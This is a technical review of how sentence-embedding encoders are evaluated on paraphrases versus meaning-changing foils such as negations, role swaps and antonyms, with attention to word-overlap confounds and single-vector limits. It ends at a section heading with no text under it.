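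*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tests invariance and sensitivity together by comparing the effect of adding a negation with that of adding words that don't change the meaning. Both changes insert words into the original sentence, so neither version has the large advantage in word overlap that an antonym substitution has over a free paraphrase. Only some encoders could distinguish the two kinds of change, and some reacted strongly to the position of words. The researchers had also considered synonyms and antonyms, but their sentences contained too few replaceable words.

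Small differences in cosine need the same caution with newer encoders as with Bloom. Karimi and colleagues used VISLA, a set of triplets based on image captions, to compare paraphrases with foils that had similar wording. E5, GTE and BGE, three encoders designed mainly for search, gave paraphrases only slightly higher average cosines than foils. The researchers conclude that these encoders are poor at fine distinctions, but E5 is known to produce cosines in a narrow range, and triplet accuracy can be high despite a small average difference if paraphrases consistently score above foils.

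*PTEB* (2025) reports paraphrase results for larger and newer encoders. It uses a language model to paraphrase the sentences in existing benchmarks, then scores the encoders again. If the paraphrases keep the original meaning and an encoder is invariant to wording, its score should stay the same. Across nine sets of human similarity ratings, Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 84.90 to 79.87, and the average loss for five encoders was 3.89 points. EmbeddingGemma lost only 1.69 points, but it started from 69.31, so it was still well behind. Some of these losses may come from the paraphrasing, because even a slight change in meaning can make the original human rating wrong.

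## Tests that edit a graph of the sentence's meaning

Changing the words of a sentence gives limited control over its meaning, so Sentence Smith, by Li and colleagues, edits a graph of the meaning instead. ALEE, by Michail and colleagues, applies the same method to translations and paragraphs.

Encoders handled negation better than swapped roles in both studies, although the Sentence Smith paper's own summary suggests otherwise.

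### A graph of who does what to whom

The graphs use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation from 2013. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has three nodes and two labelled edges:

```
bite-01
├── ARG0: snake
└── ARG1: tiger
```

ARG0 marks the biter and ARG1 the victim. The number in "bite-01" identifies one dictionary sense of the verb. The graph omits articles, word order and whether the sentence is active or passive, so "A tiger is being bitten by a snake" has the same graph. A rule that exchanges the snake and the tiger therefore works on either wording.

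AMR also records little about tense, so a program that turns the graph back into text has to guess it. AMR represents scope poorly too, meaning which part of a sentence a "not" applies to.

### From sentence to foil

Sentence Smith has four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph. It is a neural network based on BART, a language model from 2019 that turns one text into another.
2. A hand-written rule edits the graph.
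3. A second network, also based on BART, generates a sentence from the edited graph.
4. An entailment model compares the new sentence with the original, and the system discards unsuitable results.

Rules can be chained. For example, deleting the tiger and negating the verb gives a sentence about a harmless snake. Li and colleagues made foils with five edits, each applied on its own.

| Edit | Change to the graph | Example |
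|---|---|---|
| Negation | Attach a negative marker to a random node | The snake does not bite the tiger. |
| Role swap | Exchange two random nodes | The tiger bites the snake. |
| Removal of a detail | Delete a random node at the end of a branch | The snake bites. |
| Antonym | Replace a node's word with its opposite in WordNet | "The big snake" becomes "the small snake". |
| More general term | Replace a node's word with a broader one in WordNet | The animal bites the tiger. |

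The categories overlap somewhat. AMR represents "not" as a node at the end of a branch, so removing a detail can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, the data set lists the change from "The reason for the crash is not known" to "The reason for the crash was known" as a removal.

Li and colleagues use one sentence, "I'm happy that things are going so well", to illustrate all five edits and their main filter, which keeps only clear contradictions.

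| Edit | Generated sentence | Kept by the main filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | I'm happy things aren't going so well for me. | Yes |
| Role swap | So happy things are going so well for me. | No |
| Removal of a detail | Happy things are going so well. | No, 96.2% probability of entailment |
| Antonym | I'm happy things are stopping so well. | Yes |
| More general term | I'm happy the attributes are going so well. | No, neither entailed nor contradicted |

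The alternative filter, which selects less clear-cut foils, would have kept only the role swap, so the two filters produce tests of different contrasts from the same sentence.

### Slips by the parser and the generator

Some foils contain unintended changes. In an antonym foil, the minister David Willetts became "David Blankts". One role swap turned "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" into "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". Another foil, meant only to lose a detail, changed "her" 90th birthday to "his" and the Neon Museum to the "Neo Museum".

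These foils would still pass the human check, in which annotators judged 98% to 100% of the sample to have changed in meaning. But the paraphrases in the same triplets spell the names correctly, so an encoder could pass the test by distinguishing "Blankts" from "Willetts". A good control would be a sentence generated from the unedited graph, which would contain similar slips but keep the original meaning. Comparing it with the foil would isolate the effect of the edit. Neither study reports such a control.

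### Results for 29 encoders

Li and colleagues added foils to existing paraphrase pairs from two sources. This produced 1,737 triplets from PAWS and 11,456 from paraphrases written by ChatGPT. On average, the PAWS paraphrases share 90% of their distinct words with the originals, and the ChatGPT paraphrases share 40%.

In one of the ChatGPT triplets, the original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", and the foil only changes the original's "need" to "don't need". The original shares 10 of 11 distinct words with the foil but only 4 of 15 with the paraphrase, so an encoder that mostly tracks shared words will choose the foil.

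These are the percentages of triplets that some of the encoders passed:

| Encoder | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| e5-base-v2 | 94.2 | 71.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 93.2 | 55.7 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 |
| SGPT-125M | 76.6 | 38.9 |
| Averaged Komninos vectors | 91.4 | 32.6 |
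| Mean of all 29 | 91.9 | 58.3 |

Like the GloVe encoder, the Komninos encoder averages fixed word vectors, so it cannot represent word order, yet it passed 91.4% of the PAWS triplets. Many PAWS paraphrases rearrange the words of the original, which hardly affects an average, while the foil usually adds or changes a word. High scores on the PAWS triplets are therefore poor evidence that an encoder represents meaning. On the ChatGPT triplets, the Komninos encoder came last with 32.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

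LaBSE's performance also depends heavily on the kind of paraphrase. It had the best score on PAWS but a middling one on the ChatGPT set, where the right answer is a free rewording.

*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* found a similar weakness with another type of graph, taken from 163 ontologies in fields such as biomedicine and geography. The researchers edited the graphs and used a language model to write the sentences. They made the foils share more words with the original than the correct sentences did, and a general-purpose MPNet encoder could not tell the foils from the correct sentences.

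The top score of sentence-t5-large is more convincing. Google finished training this encoder on entailment data, which might help it with clear contradictions, but it also came first on the subtler foils from the alternative filter, passing 72.6% of those triplets. With these foils, the average for all 29 encoders fell only from 58.3% to 55.1%.

### Which edits cause the most errors

Li and colleagues report that antonyms account for 31.0% of the encoder errors caused by foils, negations for 29.2%, and more general terms for 8.7%. They conclude that encoders capture negation poorly and that more general terms are the least likely to cause an error.

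However, the five percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all errors rather than failure rates. Antonyms and negations also make up about two thirds of the triplets. The next table compares the shares of errors with the shares of triplets, and its last column estimates failure rates from each encoder's overall accuracy, assuming that the published shares pool both sets and all 29 encoders.

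| Edit | Share of triplets (%) | Share of errors (%) | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | 15.7 | 20.8 | 49 |
| More general term | 7.8 | 8.7 | 42 |
| Removal of a detail | 9.6 | 10.3 | 40 |
| Antonym | 30.0 | 31.0 | 39 |
| Negation | 36.9 | 29.2 | 29 |

Role swaps now rank as the hardest edit and negation as the easiest. This also holds if the shares describe only the ChatGPT set, although the rates rise to 57% for role swaps and 33% for negation. The other three edits are too close to rank.

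Results vary a lot between encoders. Li and colleagues report that sentence-t5-large did well on all five edits, but a few encoders passed 40% or fewer of the negation triplets in the ChatGPT set.

### ALEE compares both English sentences with a translation

One ALEE triplet contains the English sentences "The doctor believes the treatment works" and "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works", and a translation of the first, "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna". The translation is in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland. The encoder passes if it places the translation closer to the first English sentence than to the second.

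This design removes most of the advantage that foils have in Sentence Smith, where the foil is a near copy of the reference sentence. Here, the reference is in another language and usually shares only names and a few related words with either candidate.

Michail and colleagues dropped the removal of details and kept the other four edits. They also narrowed the role swap, which now exchanges only the agent and the patient, such as the biter and the bitten. The sentences come from three collections of translations:

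- FLORES-200 has 1,012 English sentences in 200 languages.
- WMT24++ has 818 usable texts in 61 languages, some of them paragraphs.
- BOUQuET has 854 sentences and 198 paragraphs in 275 languages.

The researchers inspected 200 foils from each collection and judged at least 99% to be valid and 96% to 98% to be grammatical. Valid foils can still be quite odd. In one FLORES sentence, tidal forces between the dark matter of two galaxies would cause an effect that a team was looking for. In the foil, the team is "forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken".

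### Scores by encoder and edit

The study covers 14 encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters and three Qwen3 encoders of similar or larger size. The scores below are percentages of triplets passed, averaged over edits and languages.

| Encoder | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | BOUQuET | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 90.5 | 89.9 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| LaBSE | 89.6 | 91.7 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
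| Multilingual E5-large | 89.0 | 88.3 | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.2 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 80.2 | 84.9 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 77.7 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 75.2 |
| Granite (107 million parameters) | 71.6 | 75.9 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

Size helped within the Qwen3 family, but the version with eight billion parameters still scored about eight points below LaBSE.

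Michail and colleagues prompted the winner, Multilingual E5-large-instruct, to "Represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives", which nearly describes the test. The prompt may partly explain the model's lead of up to five points on BOUQuET over the ordinary Multilingual E5-large. But the prompt alone isn't enough for a good score, since the Qwen3 encoders had the same one and did not do well.

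Averaging the published scores of all 17 encoders gives these results by edit:

| Collection | Negation | Role swap | Antonym | More general term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| WMT24++ | 84.1 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| BOUQuET | 76.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 70.8 |

Negation was the easiest edit in every collection, but on WMT24++ it led antonyms and more general terms by only about one point. The ranking of the other three edits varied by collection. On BOUQuET, however, LaBSE scored lowest on negation (80.7%) and highest on more general terms (84.7%), perhaps because it was trained on translations rather than entailment data.

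The scores for replacing a word with a more general term need the most caution. This change doesn't contradict the original sentence, because a snake that bites a tiger is also an animal that bites a tiger. A translation that mentions a snake should still score closer to the sentence with "snake" than to the one with "animal", but the gap can reasonably be small, and a wrong ranking does less harm than it would with a contradiction.

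ALEE's filter is also likely to reject a correct substitution of a more general term, because it rejects any foil for which the entailment model finds more than an 80% probability of entailment in either direction. Negation reverses the direction of entailment but doesn't avoid the problem. In Li and colleagues' example, "Penguins can't fly" becomes "Birds can't fly", which entails the original. Michail and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say that the threshold worked best in practice for avoiding false foils. Of the 1,012 FLORES sentences, 216 yielded a foil with a more general term, compared with 558 for negation. The foils that passed the filter probably include many in which the broader word was a poor fit or the generator changed something else.

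### Longer texts

ALEE edits one sentence per paragraph. It tries the first sentence and moves to the next only if the edit fails the entailment check, either for the sentence alone or for the whole paragraph, so most edits are probably near the beginning of the paragraph.

Accuracy fell by 16.0% from sentences to paragraphs on BOUQuET. On WMT24++, where the researchers divided the texts into three groups by length, it fell by 9.4% from the shortest group to the middle one and by 15.4% from the shortest to the longest.

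A smaller change to the embedding can't fully explain this, because triplet accuracy ignores the size of the lead. A simplified encoder helps to show what else could go wrong. Suppose the embedding of a paragraph is the average of its *k* sentence vectors. The translation has sentence vectors *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, and the foil replaces the first English sentence, *o*₁, with *f*₁. Ignoring differences in vector length, the original wins if this quantity is positive:

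$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big[t_1\cdot(o_1-f_1)+\sum_{j=2}^{k}t_j\cdot(o_1-f_1)\Big]$$

The first term is the comparison that a single-sentence test makes. Each of the others compares the edit with a sentence unrelated to it. A five-sentence paragraph has four such terms, which can outweigh the first if they happen to favor the foil. Real encoders process the sentences together, so this is only a sketch of how extra text could turn correct answers into errors.

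### Languages

ALEE scores also depend on how well an encoder handles each language. An encoder that cannot process a language at all will be right about half the time on every edit in that language, however well it handles antonyms in English. Michail and colleagues compared each language's average score with the amount of text it has in CC-100, a web collection used to train the base model of five of the 14 smaller encoders. The rank correlation was 0.766 on FLORES-200 and 0.733 on BOUQuET. A low average over 275 languages may therefore result more from languages the encoder cannot process than from difficulty with negation or roles.

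The amount of data for later contrastive training may matter more than the amount of pre-training text. The developers published both amounts by language for one encoder, GTE Multilingual. On WMT24++, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.638 with the amount of contrastive data and 0.340 with the amount of pre-training data. The gap was smaller on FLORES-200 (0.681 against 0.554) and BOUQuET (0.619 against 0.548). Languages with a lot of one kind of data usually have a lot of the other, so these correlations can't fully separate the two effects.

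Scores were also lower for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces, with rank correlations from −0.516 to −0.786. This is hardly independent evidence, because a tokenizer learns its vocabulary from text and splits words more finely in languages that are rare in that text.

Encoders typically scored 10% to 20% below their overall averages on Romansh, a language with roughly 60,000 speakers and very little text. The 14 smaller encoders averaged 74.6% on Rumantsch Grischun, the standardized written form, and 70.0% on Sutsilvan, which has about 1,000 speakers. LaBSE led on WMT24++, but Multilingual E5-large-instruct was about level with it on the Romansh varieties. Someone choosing an encoder for a small language should therefore test it on that language.

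All of ALEE's edits are in English, so it tests only contrasts that English sentences express. Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, avoided this limit by having a language model write misleading sentences for German and French news. Encoders trained for search did better when the researchers first translated the text into English, while encoders trained to match translations did best when comparing German and French directly.

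## Tests that hold word overlap constant

ALEE limits the influence of shared words by putting the reference sentence in another language. A tester can also do this within one language by choosing right and wrong answers that share about the same number of words with the original. With this control, the best encoders place most paraphrases closer to the original than sentences that reverse its meaning. Older antonym tests had suggested that hardly any encoder could do this. Changes in word order remain difficult for encoders.

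### How shared words can decide a test

Word overlap is a confounder in antonym and negation tests. A sentence that reverses the original's meaning usually keeps far more of its words than a free paraphrase does, so the two differ in overlap as well as meaning, and overlap alone could produce the result.

Here are four versions of "Lock the door before the guests arrive," with their Jaccard indices. The index is the number of words a version shares with the original divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences together.

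| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Many shared words | Lock the door before the visitors arrive. (0.71) | Unlock the door before the guests arrive. (0.71) |
| Few shared words | Make sure that the entrance is secured by the time visitors come. (0.06) | Make sure that the entrance is open by the time visitors come. (0.06) |

Suppose a scorer returns the Jaccard index of the words in two sentences. A typical antonym test compares "Unlock the door before the guests arrive" with a one-word reversal and a free rewording. The reversal scores 0.71 and the paraphrase 0.06. If every item looks like this, every same-meaning pair scores below every opposite pair, and the AUROC is 0. The scorer then seems to rank meaning exactly backwards, although it uses no information about meaning.

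Using all four versions corrects this by giving four comparisons between a same-meaning version and an opposite-meaning one. The scorer ranks one pair correctly (0.71 against 0.06), ranks one incorrectly (0.06 against 0.71) and ties on the two where the overlap is equal. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5, which is chance level and the correct result.

The gap in this example is realistic. In the texts used for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, the average Jaccard index with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full paraphrases.

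In other collections, word overlap helps predict the right answer. The Quora collection has about 1,000 pairs of questions that contain exactly the same words, and 80% of them are paraphrases, according to *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, the Jaccard index alone had a correlation of 0.751 with expert ratings of 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, compared with 0.819 for the best single encoder. An encoder that mostly follows shared words can therefore score well on an ordinary benchmark and worse than chance on an antonym test.

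### PAWS: same words, different meaning

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) so that shared words would not reliably indicate shared meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not "Flights from Florida to New York". PAWS contains many paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs, all with high word overlap.

The researchers made the pairs in two ways. The first was word swapping. A program labeled each word by its part of speech, or as a person, place or organization, and exchanged words with the same label. A language model then picked the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3% of the source sentences gave a usable swap, and most swaps changed the meaning (88% for Wikipedia sentences and 67% for Quora questions).

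Swapping alone would therefore have given too few paraphrases. To get more, the researchers translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept results that used nearly the same words as the originals. About 95% of these were paraphrases. Annotators corrected or rejected unnatural swapped sentences. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The whole collection has 108,463 pairs.

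Six models learned to recognize duplicate Quora questions, with and without about 12,000 PAWS pairs in their training data. These are the accuracies of four of them, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS pairs from Quora | The same, after PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Recurrent encoder | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

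Only 31.3% of the PAWS pairs from Quora are paraphrases, so always answering "different" would score about 69% and always answering "same" about 31%. Models trained without PAWS scored close to 31%, evidently because they had learned from Quora that questions with the same words are duplicates.

BERT's 85.0% is weak evidence about embeddings, however, because BERT, like DIIN, processes the two sentences together. The first two models in the table produce a separate embedding for each sentence and compare the embeddings by cosine. Even after PAWS training, both scored below the 69% that always answering "different" would give.

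PAWS doesn't balance word overlap perfectly. In the Wikipedia part, swapping words keeps the same words in the sentence, while translating it into German and back may replace a few. The pairs with different meanings therefore tend to have slightly more overlap, which still puts an encoder that relies on shared words at a disadvantage.

In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) chose PAWS pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had nearly the same average word overlap. On 900 English pairs, most encoders designed for search had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65. The best of 19 reached 0.70, and an encoder with seven billion parameters got 0.61. Small classifiers trained on the hidden states of language models that read both sentences together reached 0.90 to 0.96 on the same pairs, so the pairs themselves don't explain the encoders' low scores.

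On Quora questions with matched word overlap, three of the same encoders scored between 0.81 and 0.83. Two questions can share many words and still ask about different things, so an encoder can often tell them apart by topic. PAWS removes this cue, so its low scores come from both the kind of change it tests and the control for overlap.

Deng's results also support pairing each original with both a duplicate and a non-duplicate. On the matched Quora questions, classifiers trained on two separately produced embeddings scored 0.72 to 0.77. In a second set, each original question appeared once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate, so the original alone gave no clue to the answer. The classifiers scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on this set, so some of their earlier success probably came from cues in single questions.

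### Crossing meaning with overlap

PAWS covers only the top row of the locked-door table because all its pairs share most of their words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* covers all four cells with a 2 × 2 design, which crosses meaning (same or opposite) with word overlap (high or low).

The study has two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses are distinct and one about whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Each task has ten original sentences with four versions each, for 80 pairs in total. In the first corpus, which was written by hand, average overlap within a single level differed between the two meanings (0.721 and 0.520). For the final corpus, a language model generated the sentences, and the author matched the overlap separately for each original without consulting any encoder.

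The comparisons use nine encoder configurations from seven models, some of which appear twice with a different prompt or embedding length. With two tasks, this gives 18 results for each comparison.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases with few shared words against reversals with many | Exactly 0 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the others |
| Same meaning against opposite meaning, at equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
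| Many shared words against few, with meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The uneven comparison made every encoder look like the scorer that only counts shared words. With overlap held constant, the same encoders ranged from chance to fairly good, with a median of about 0.73. The last row shows that cosine followed wording almost perfectly, partly because the design makes the two levels of overlap very different. When the author compared pairs whose overlap differed much less, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

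The test closest to an antonym test compares reversals with paraphrases, both with a Jaccard index of about 0.72. In this test, the two strongest configurations, from the BGE and mxbai families, scored 0.900 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the second, so these encoders clearly respond to more than shared words.

The study is too small to rank encoders precisely. With ten pairs per cell, the 95% confidence interval for BGE's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 results for this comparison were reliably above chance. The pairs are all short software and clinical instructions generated by a single language model, and one annotator labelled them all. The evidence for the collapse under the uneven design is much stronger. If paraphrases and reversals were equally likely to score higher, complete separation across ten originals would happen only about 0.2% of the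 time, but it happened in 13 of the 18 results.

Similar studies of phrases and single words also found a strong effect of wording. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared phrase similarities before and after controlling for shared words. The models relied heavily on the individual words and showed little sign of combining them in subtle ways. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a 2 × 2 design for single words. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of "bank" with different meanings shared more activity than two different words with the same meaning.

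### Adding one word either way

Another way to equalize the change in wording is to make the same kind of edit in both versions. HEROS does this for synonyms and antonyms by replacing one word in each case. Its negations are less comparable, because adding "not" to a sentence of ten different words gives a Jaccard index of 10/11 (0.91), while replacing one word gives 9/11 (0.82).

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* compares two insertions instead. A program adds either an article ("a" or "the" in English, "de" or "het" in Dutch) or a negation ("not" or "niet") before a randomly chosen word. For example, the Dutch skill description "beslissingen maken" ("making decisions") might become "de beslissingen maken" or "niet beslissingen maken". The program makes up to three versions of each kind per sentence and chooses the positions for both kinds from the same list.

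The researchers then measure the cosine between each version and its original. They draw one smoothed curve for the distribution of cosines with articles and another for those with negations, and call the pair Concept Separation Curves. For an encoder that registers negation, the article curve should lie close to 1 and the negation curve further to the left. The summary score is the area that the curves share:

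$$A=\sum_i \min(a_i,n_i)$$

Here *a*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ are the heights of the article and negation curves at cosine *i*, scaled so that each curve adds up to 1. The shared area *A* is 0 if the curves are separate and 1 if they are identical. With equally many versions of each kind, the best possible guess from the cosine alone is right with probability 1 − *A*/2, which is 99% for a shared area of 0.02 and 51% for a shared area of 0.98.

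The texts were Dutch skill descriptions, English survey questions, and web sentences in both languages.

| Model | Dutch skills | Dutch web, short sentences | Dutch web, all | English web, short sentences | English web, all | English survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP's Dutch BERT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
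| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| RobBERT | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The Dutch BERT model separated the insertions best in Dutch but poorly in English, where LaBSE did best. As in ALEE, longer texts made the task harder for both.

A low score doesn't prove that a model represents negation. TF-IDF only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, yet it scored 0.30 on the Dutch skills, better than most of the neural models. It can separate "niet" from "de" only because one is more common than the other, and this difference could help a neural encoder too. The score also doesn't show which curve is closer to 1. For fastText, an older model based on word vectors, the negated skill descriptions were more similar to the originals than those with an extra article, so interpreting the score also requires looking at the curves.

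The results for MPNet are hard to believe. Many of its cosines were close to −1, meaning that one extra word had almost reversed the embedding's direction. The researchers attribute this to the shifted positions of the later words. But adding "not" also shifts later words in HEROS, and Chiang and colleagues still got high similarities there from three MPNet encoders. An error in how the researchers ran the model seems at least as likely.

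A comparison is harder to interpret when the insertions differ even slightly in length. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a 44-word sentence about grants. With SONAR, a multilingual encoder, the changed sentence has a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a negated version has a cosine of 0.98. But the harmless change adds two words, and a negation may need only one. "Very well" also makes the claim slightly stronger.

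### What remains of the older findings

In 2023 and again in 2024, Mahajan and colleagues found that most encoders placed an antonym version of a sentence closer to the original than a paraphrase. On Quora questions and news sentences, however, word overlap was uneven, and a scorer that only counts shared words would probably also have placed the antonym version closer. These results therefore can't show that the encoders miss opposite meanings. The researchers suggested in 2023 that high overlap might be the cause.

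The failures on PAWS-Wiki are stronger evidence because word overlap is more even there. Mahajan and colleagues report that Sentence-BERT gave versions with one synonym an average cosine similarity of 0.964, about the same as its average for the paraphrases. Sentence-BERT should therefore have passed most items if an antonym had moved the embedding clearly further than a synonym. The encoders of that time were still weak on antonyms, at least when the antonyms were chosen automatically and the sentences came from Wikipedia.

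The biomedical study's results should be read with more caution. All six of its models gave negated and antonym pairs higher average cosines than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. For Sent2Vec, the averages were 0.967 for negated pairs, 0.983 for antonym pairs and 0.706 for highly similar pairs. But the three groups contained only 13, 7 and 11 pairs, and the highly similar pairs were probably much freer rewordings, so their lower word overlap could explain their lower cosines.

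Word overlap was most uneven in the scrambling test. A scrambled sentence contains every word of the original, so its Jaccard index is 1, which no paraphrase can exceed. PAWS tests word order much more fairly, and the encoders in Deng's study still did only slightly better than chance on it. This result supports the older conclusion that encoders represent word order poorly, although the scrambling test that first suggested it was flawed.

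Word overlap also doesn't explain why some changes are much harder for models to detect than others. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model with 12 billion parameters. A model passed a triplet only if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the foil. Both models were nearly perfect when the foil changed a name or another entity, but did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The foils shared many words with the original in both cases.

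### Real inputs are uneven too

Tests with uneven word overlap can still be useful. People often restate an idea in new words or reverse an instruction by changing a single word. If an encoder will be used on such pairs, a test with the same imbalance can predict its errors, whatever causes them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* reports its uneven results partly for this reason.

That study also shows why even a good encoder can fail when inputs mix high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. The best cosine threshold for separating same from opposite meanings differed between the two groups by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. A threshold high enough to reject high-overlap pairs with opposite meanings will therefore also reject many low-overlap paraphrases.

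However, the imbalance varies between uses. Deng tested a search tool that uses an encoder from the BGE family to find the stored entry closest to a query. With Quora questions, where rephrased questions still share words, the right entry came first for 86.2% of queries. With PAWS sentences, 375 queries had both a right entry and a word-swapped version with a different meaning in the same database. The right entry came first in 46.8% of the results for such queries, about the same as a random choice between the two. Another 300 queries had only the word-swapped version in the database, and the tool returned an answer with high confidence for 99% of those it was scored on.

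An uneven test can therefore predict failures only where real inputs have a similar imbalance. A tester can check this by measuring word overlap in a sample of real inputs. An uneven test is also a poor way to choose between encoders, because all nine configurations failed it almost equally badly.

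## Why one vector loses these distinctions and whether training restores them

On PAWS sentences with matched word overlap, most encoders are only slightly better than chance at telling a paraphrase from a sentence that rearranges the same words. Better training might fix this, or the problem might come from comparing sentences by a single cosine. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no training can remove the problem for CLIP, a pair of encoders that maps an image and its caption to vectors with a high cosine. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) adapt the argument to text and test its predictions in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*.

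### Why closeness to the parts erases word order

The text version assumes that each sentence has one vector of length 1, that the score depends only on the cosine between two such vectors, and that nothing compares individual tokens. These assumptions hold for nearly every encoder discussed so far. The argument also requires that a sentence be close to the things it mentions and far from everything else, which search engines rely on.

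Take the two-word sentence "dog bites". Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for "dog" and "bites", and let *w*₃ to *w*ₘ be the vectors for all other words. Kang and colleagues choose the sentence vector *u* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$u\cdot a+u\cdot b-\sum_{j=3}^{m}u\cdot w_j$$

It equals *u* · (2*a* + 2*b* − *S*), where *S* is the sum of all *m* word vectors, including *a* and *b*. If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, they roughly cancel and *S* is about 0. The dot product is then largest when *u* points in the same direction as *a* + *b*:

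$$u=\frac{a+b}{\lVert a+b\rVert}$$

Averaging GloVe vectors gives "dog bites" and "bites dog" the same vector, because *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. According to the argument, any encoder that groups sentences well by content will drift towards giving reordered sentences the same vector, even if its network can represent word order.

The vectors from real encoders lie in a narrow cone, so *S* is not close to 0. Word order is still lost, because 2*a* + 2*b* − *S* is the same whichever word comes first.

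Kang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attributes. Suppose "red" adds one fixed vector whatever object it describes, and "black" adds another. Then "a red car and a black ball" and "a black car and a red ball" are sums of the same four vectors, so their embeddings are identical.

If a vector is the normalized sum of *k* unit vectors at right angles to each other, its cosine with each of them is 1/√*k*, which is 0.71 for two vectors and 0.35 for eight. There is some evidence that CLIP behaves roughly like this. The cosine between a photo and the label of one object in it falls as the number of objects rises. Kang and colleagues found that beyond six to eight objects, it is about as low as the cosine between the label and an image of random noise.

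### Gaps in the argument

Many vectors satisfy the requirement that a sentence be closer to its own words than to other words, but the proof considers only the best vector for one particular sum. Let the vectors for "dog" and "bites" be *a* = (1, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 1, 0), with unrelated words on further axes. The best vector for both word orders is about (0.71, 0.71, 0). But an encoder could give "dog bites" the vector (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and "bites dog" the vector (0.6, 0.6, −0.53). Both still have a cosine of 0.6 with each of their words and 0 with unrelated words, while their cosine with each other is only 0.44. An encoder can therefore meet the requirement and still represent word order, although the cosine with each word falls from 0.71 to 0.6.

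The proof for attributes has a similar weakness. It assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction, and Kang and colleagues show by simulation that adding random noise makes little difference. But a trained encoder could do better by adding a component that depends on which object is red, instead of random noise.

The proof for negation assumes that a text is less similar to its own negation than to any other text, an assumption many researchers would reject. The ideal vector for "not a chair" is then the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". This makes "not a chair" and "not a penguin" only as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although countless things are neither chairs nor penguins. Anyone who accepts that a sentence and its negation share a topic can reject the assumption, and the proof fails without it.

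Ralev and colleagues state the result for text as an informal theorem and refer to Kang and colleagues for the proof. Under their assumptions, if an encoder keeps sentences close to their parts, some pairs that differ only in negation, roles or the attachment of an attribute cannot be separated from paraphrases by any fixed margin. Even if this is true, the theorem doesn't estimate how many such pairs there are, so an encoder could still order most triplets correctly, as the best ones do for negation. The theorem is more useful as a prediction that training an encoder to distinguish small changes in meaning will make it worse at matching texts by topic.

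### Search quality after training on foils

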